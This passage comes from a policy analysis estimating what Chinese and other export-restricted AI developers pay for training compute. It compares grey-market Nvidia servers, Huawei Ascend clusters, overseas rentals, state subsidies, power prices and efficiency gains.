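The reference run needs about 1,400 B300s over 90 days, which is within the size of known grey-market deals. Traders have described single orders of 2,000 and 4,800 chips, although those were for slower models. The largest reported seller in China, a distributor called Gate of the Era, sold several hundred B200 servers for nearly $400 million, according to DIGITIMES. At the prices DIGITIMES quotes, that sum would buy 800 to 950 servers. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about twice that many, and they would have to be the faster B300s.

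The 18,000 servers for a 10^27 FLOP training run equal about 325,000 H100s in 8-bit speed. That is more than the 282,000 H100-equivalents in all the diversion cases Epoch AI collected for 2024 and 2025, and about half of its central estimate for all the computing power that entered China in breach of the controls. It is also a sixth of China's total computing power, much of which is used to serve users, and no single company there controls that large a share.

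A run of that size on weaker chips would need either more H20s than China ever bought or at least a year and a half of 910C production, based on the 300,000 to 600,000 chips a year given in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. The same article rates the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, although the 910C's peak speed is five times higher. For that rating to hold with the H20 at 40% utilization, the 910C would have to be at about 8%, close to the low estimate for Meituan's cluster. At that rate, the run would need more than two million 910Cs.

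Epoch AI similarly reports that, over a longer period, Chinese chips have generally been competitive on cost but available only in smaller quantities. The shortage may not last. In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's Ascend production would need at most 20,000 silicon wafers a month in its baseline forecast, while SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have advanced capacity for 45,000 by the end of that year and 80,000 in 2027. Those figures cover only processors, so the shortage could continue if Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory to go with them.

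Renting abroad was the only route that combined large quantities with a low premium. If Tencent's 100,000 Oracle chips are as fast as H100s, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month and one of 10^27 in about ten months. The British cloud company Nscale has about $3 billion in leases with Chinese customers and is to provide Tencent with 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times report. Those 6,000 chips could do the reference run in about three weeks. Chinese laboratories could lose access to large numbers of chips if the United States refuses licences to the data centres they use.

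The premium in money can be calculated only for quantities that someone will actually sell, because beyond that there is no offer to compare with the American price. By early December 2026, the Shenzhen market had arguably reached that limit even for small orders. B300s were out of stock, and buyers who wanted immediate delivery had to accept older H200s, H100s or A100s, according to 方, citing the South China Morning Post. A developer in that position must run smaller models, take longer, or switch to Chinese chips. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report that 方 also cites.

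### Who pays

A subsidy changes the developer's bill but not the total. If the state pays a share s of a run with premium k, the developer's own premium falls to

(1 − s) × k.

To bring the grey-market premium down from 4.4 to 1, the state would have to pay $29 million of the $38 million cost, or 77%. The country as a whole would still spend $38 million on a run that costs an American owner of B300s $8.7 million.

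IFP expected Beijing to subsidize at least part of the extra cost of H200s and assumed it would spend up to $15 billion. Because H200 clusters cost 50% more than B300 clusters, $15 billion would cover the whole difference on $45 billion of H200 purchases. On the grey market, where the markup is about $2.65 million per server, the same amount would cover the markup on about 5,700 servers, less than a third of the number required for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP.

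Subsidies may not help developers much when the supply of chips is fixed. If every laboratory gets money to buy the same few B300s, the laboratories bid up the price and the dealers keep most of the subsidy. Subsidies for Ascends could do more in the long run if they pay for new factories, but they can't quickly provide the memory Huawei lacks.

Local governments have offered smaller amounts to smaller companies. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that at least 17 Chinese cities had promised start-ups computing vouchers, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, to pay part of the bill for rented chips. Even $280,000 is about 3% of the cost of the reference run at American prices, so the vouchers help with fine-tuning and experiments but make little difference to large-scale training.

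Cheap electricity has a similarly small effect. Fortune (2026) reports that power can cost as little as five cents per kilowatt-hour in western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, compared with 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. ChinaTalk uses an American industrial average of nine cents. Before cooling, the reference run uses about 5.8 million kilowatt-hours on B300s, which would cost $520,000 at the American average and $290,000 in Gansu. The difference is less than 1% of the run's cost on grey-market servers. On 910Cs at 18% utilization, the run uses about 30 million kilowatt-hours, which cost $1.5 million even at five cents, almost three times the cost of powering the B300s at the American average.

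Cheap power is more valuable where electricity limits how many data centres a country can build. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare generating capacity by 2030, according to Fortune, while American developers face long delays for grid connections. Spare capacity lets China run large numbers of inefficient chips if it can get them.

Part of the premium is a transfer and part is waste. The 25% charge on H200s goes to the US government, and the grey-market markup goes to dealers. Many of these dealers are in China, and when one of them receives the markup, China as a whole loses less than the laboratory does. When an Ascend cluster runs at low utilization, nobody gains from the chip-hours and electricity it wastes.

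### Do efficient methods cancel the premium?

Some observers argue that the premium no longer matters because Chinese labs, short of chips, have learned to train good models with much less computation. They usually cite DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on H800s for a reported $5.6 million in rented chip time.

Suppose a new method cuts the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor e. A restricted developer who used to pay k × C now pays k × C ÷ e. If e is larger than k, the developer can reach that capability for less than an unrestricted rival used to pay. Such gains help explain why Chinese models have stayed closer to American ones than one would expect from hardware prices.

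But if the restricted developer publishes the method, as DeepSeek did, the rival can use it too. The rival's cost then falls to C ÷ e, and the ratio between the two developers' costs is k again. The method doesn't change what either developer pays for a fixed 10^25 FLOP. The rival can also spend its savings on a larger run, which the restricted developer may be unable to match because its chip supply is limited.

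A laboratory that kept a more efficient training method secret would keep its advantage for a while. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory would need methods about 17 months ahead of its rivals' to cancel a premium of 4.4. No Chinese laboratory has shown a lead that long, and most of the leading Chinese laboratories publish their models and much of their technique.

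Some innovations do reduce the premium, because they solve problems that only restricted developers have. DeepSeek's engineers arranged their training to hide much of the delay from the H800's slow links, which would have helped a developer with H100s less. The software that Meituan and China Telecom wrote to raise utilization on domestic chips is an even clearer case, because it lowers the cost of each FLOP on Ascends and doesn't help users of Nvidia hardware. Raising utilization from 18% to 36% would cut the Ascend premium from 4.1 to about 2.

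Scarcity also makes new methods harder to find. Researchers test ideas by training many small models, and they have to check the promising ideas at a larger scale. A lab with fewer chips has a stronger incentive to save computation but can run fewer of these tests.

### Russia, Iran and smaller states

Russia and Iran face the same American limits on advanced chips as China but lack its market, dealers and chip industry. Buyers from both countries can get chips in Shenzhen, where one trader's Russian and Iranian customers are private individuals, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Hatszoros áron árulják az Nvidia chipjeit Kínában* (2026). Such buyers pay the Shenzhen price plus the cost of getting the chips home.

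There are no published prices for Moscow or Tehran. If the onward journey added 20% to the Chinese price, a B300 server would have cost about seven times the American price in November 2026, and the premium would have been 5.2 by the same formula that gives 4.4 for China. At the end of 2025 the premium would have been only 1.3. Most of the increase came from Chinese demand and from enforcement aimed at supplies to China.

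The other routes are mostly worse for these countries. They could not stockpile A800s, H800s or H20s on the scale that Chinese companies did, because Nvidia designed those chips for the Chinese market and shipped them there in bulk. Any Ascend clusters that Huawei rents out abroad come from a supply too small to meet demand even in China. A country that trains only one or two models can't spread the labour cost of moving to Ascends over many runs, as large Chinese companies can. It would depend heavily on software that Chinese developers have already written and shared.

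But a smaller state may need far fewer chips. With 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the reference run, a developer can train a model with 10 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. That takes 50 days on 256 B300s. Traders in China called orders of about that many chips typical in 2024. The 32 servers that hold these chips would cost about $100 million in Shenzhen at November prices, compared with $18 million in the United States. The extra cost of about $80 million would deter most companies and universities, but a government that considered the model important for security could afford it.

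Older chips make a run of this size cheaper. At the highest price that James reported in June, 100 used A100 servers would cost $8.2 million and finish the run in about four months. Prices have probably risen since, and the buyer would have to accept more breakdowns and higher electricity bills. Still, a few hundred old chips are much easier to find than the 10,000 needed to finish the reference run in three months.

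Renting abroad may also remain possible at this scale. The November 2026 rule's threshold is slightly over 200 B300s, and a cluster just under it could do a run of 10^24 FLOP in about two months. Other sanctions are a bigger obstacle for Iran, since they bar American companies from most business there and make many foreign companies reluctant to deal with Iranian customers.

Many governments could avoid large-scale training by downloading an open Chinese model and adapting it. They would then pay the premium only on fine-tuning and on the chips that run the model, and a few servers may be enough.

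The Chinese figures therefore apply only partly to other restricted states. The grey-market price is probably a minimum for Russia and Iran, and the Ascend estimates leave out labour costs that would be proportionally larger for a small programme. A state training at 10^26 FLOP would run out of sellers sooner than a Chinese laboratory does, but at 10^24 FLOP the limit on how many chips it can buy hardly matters, and the main constraint is its budget.
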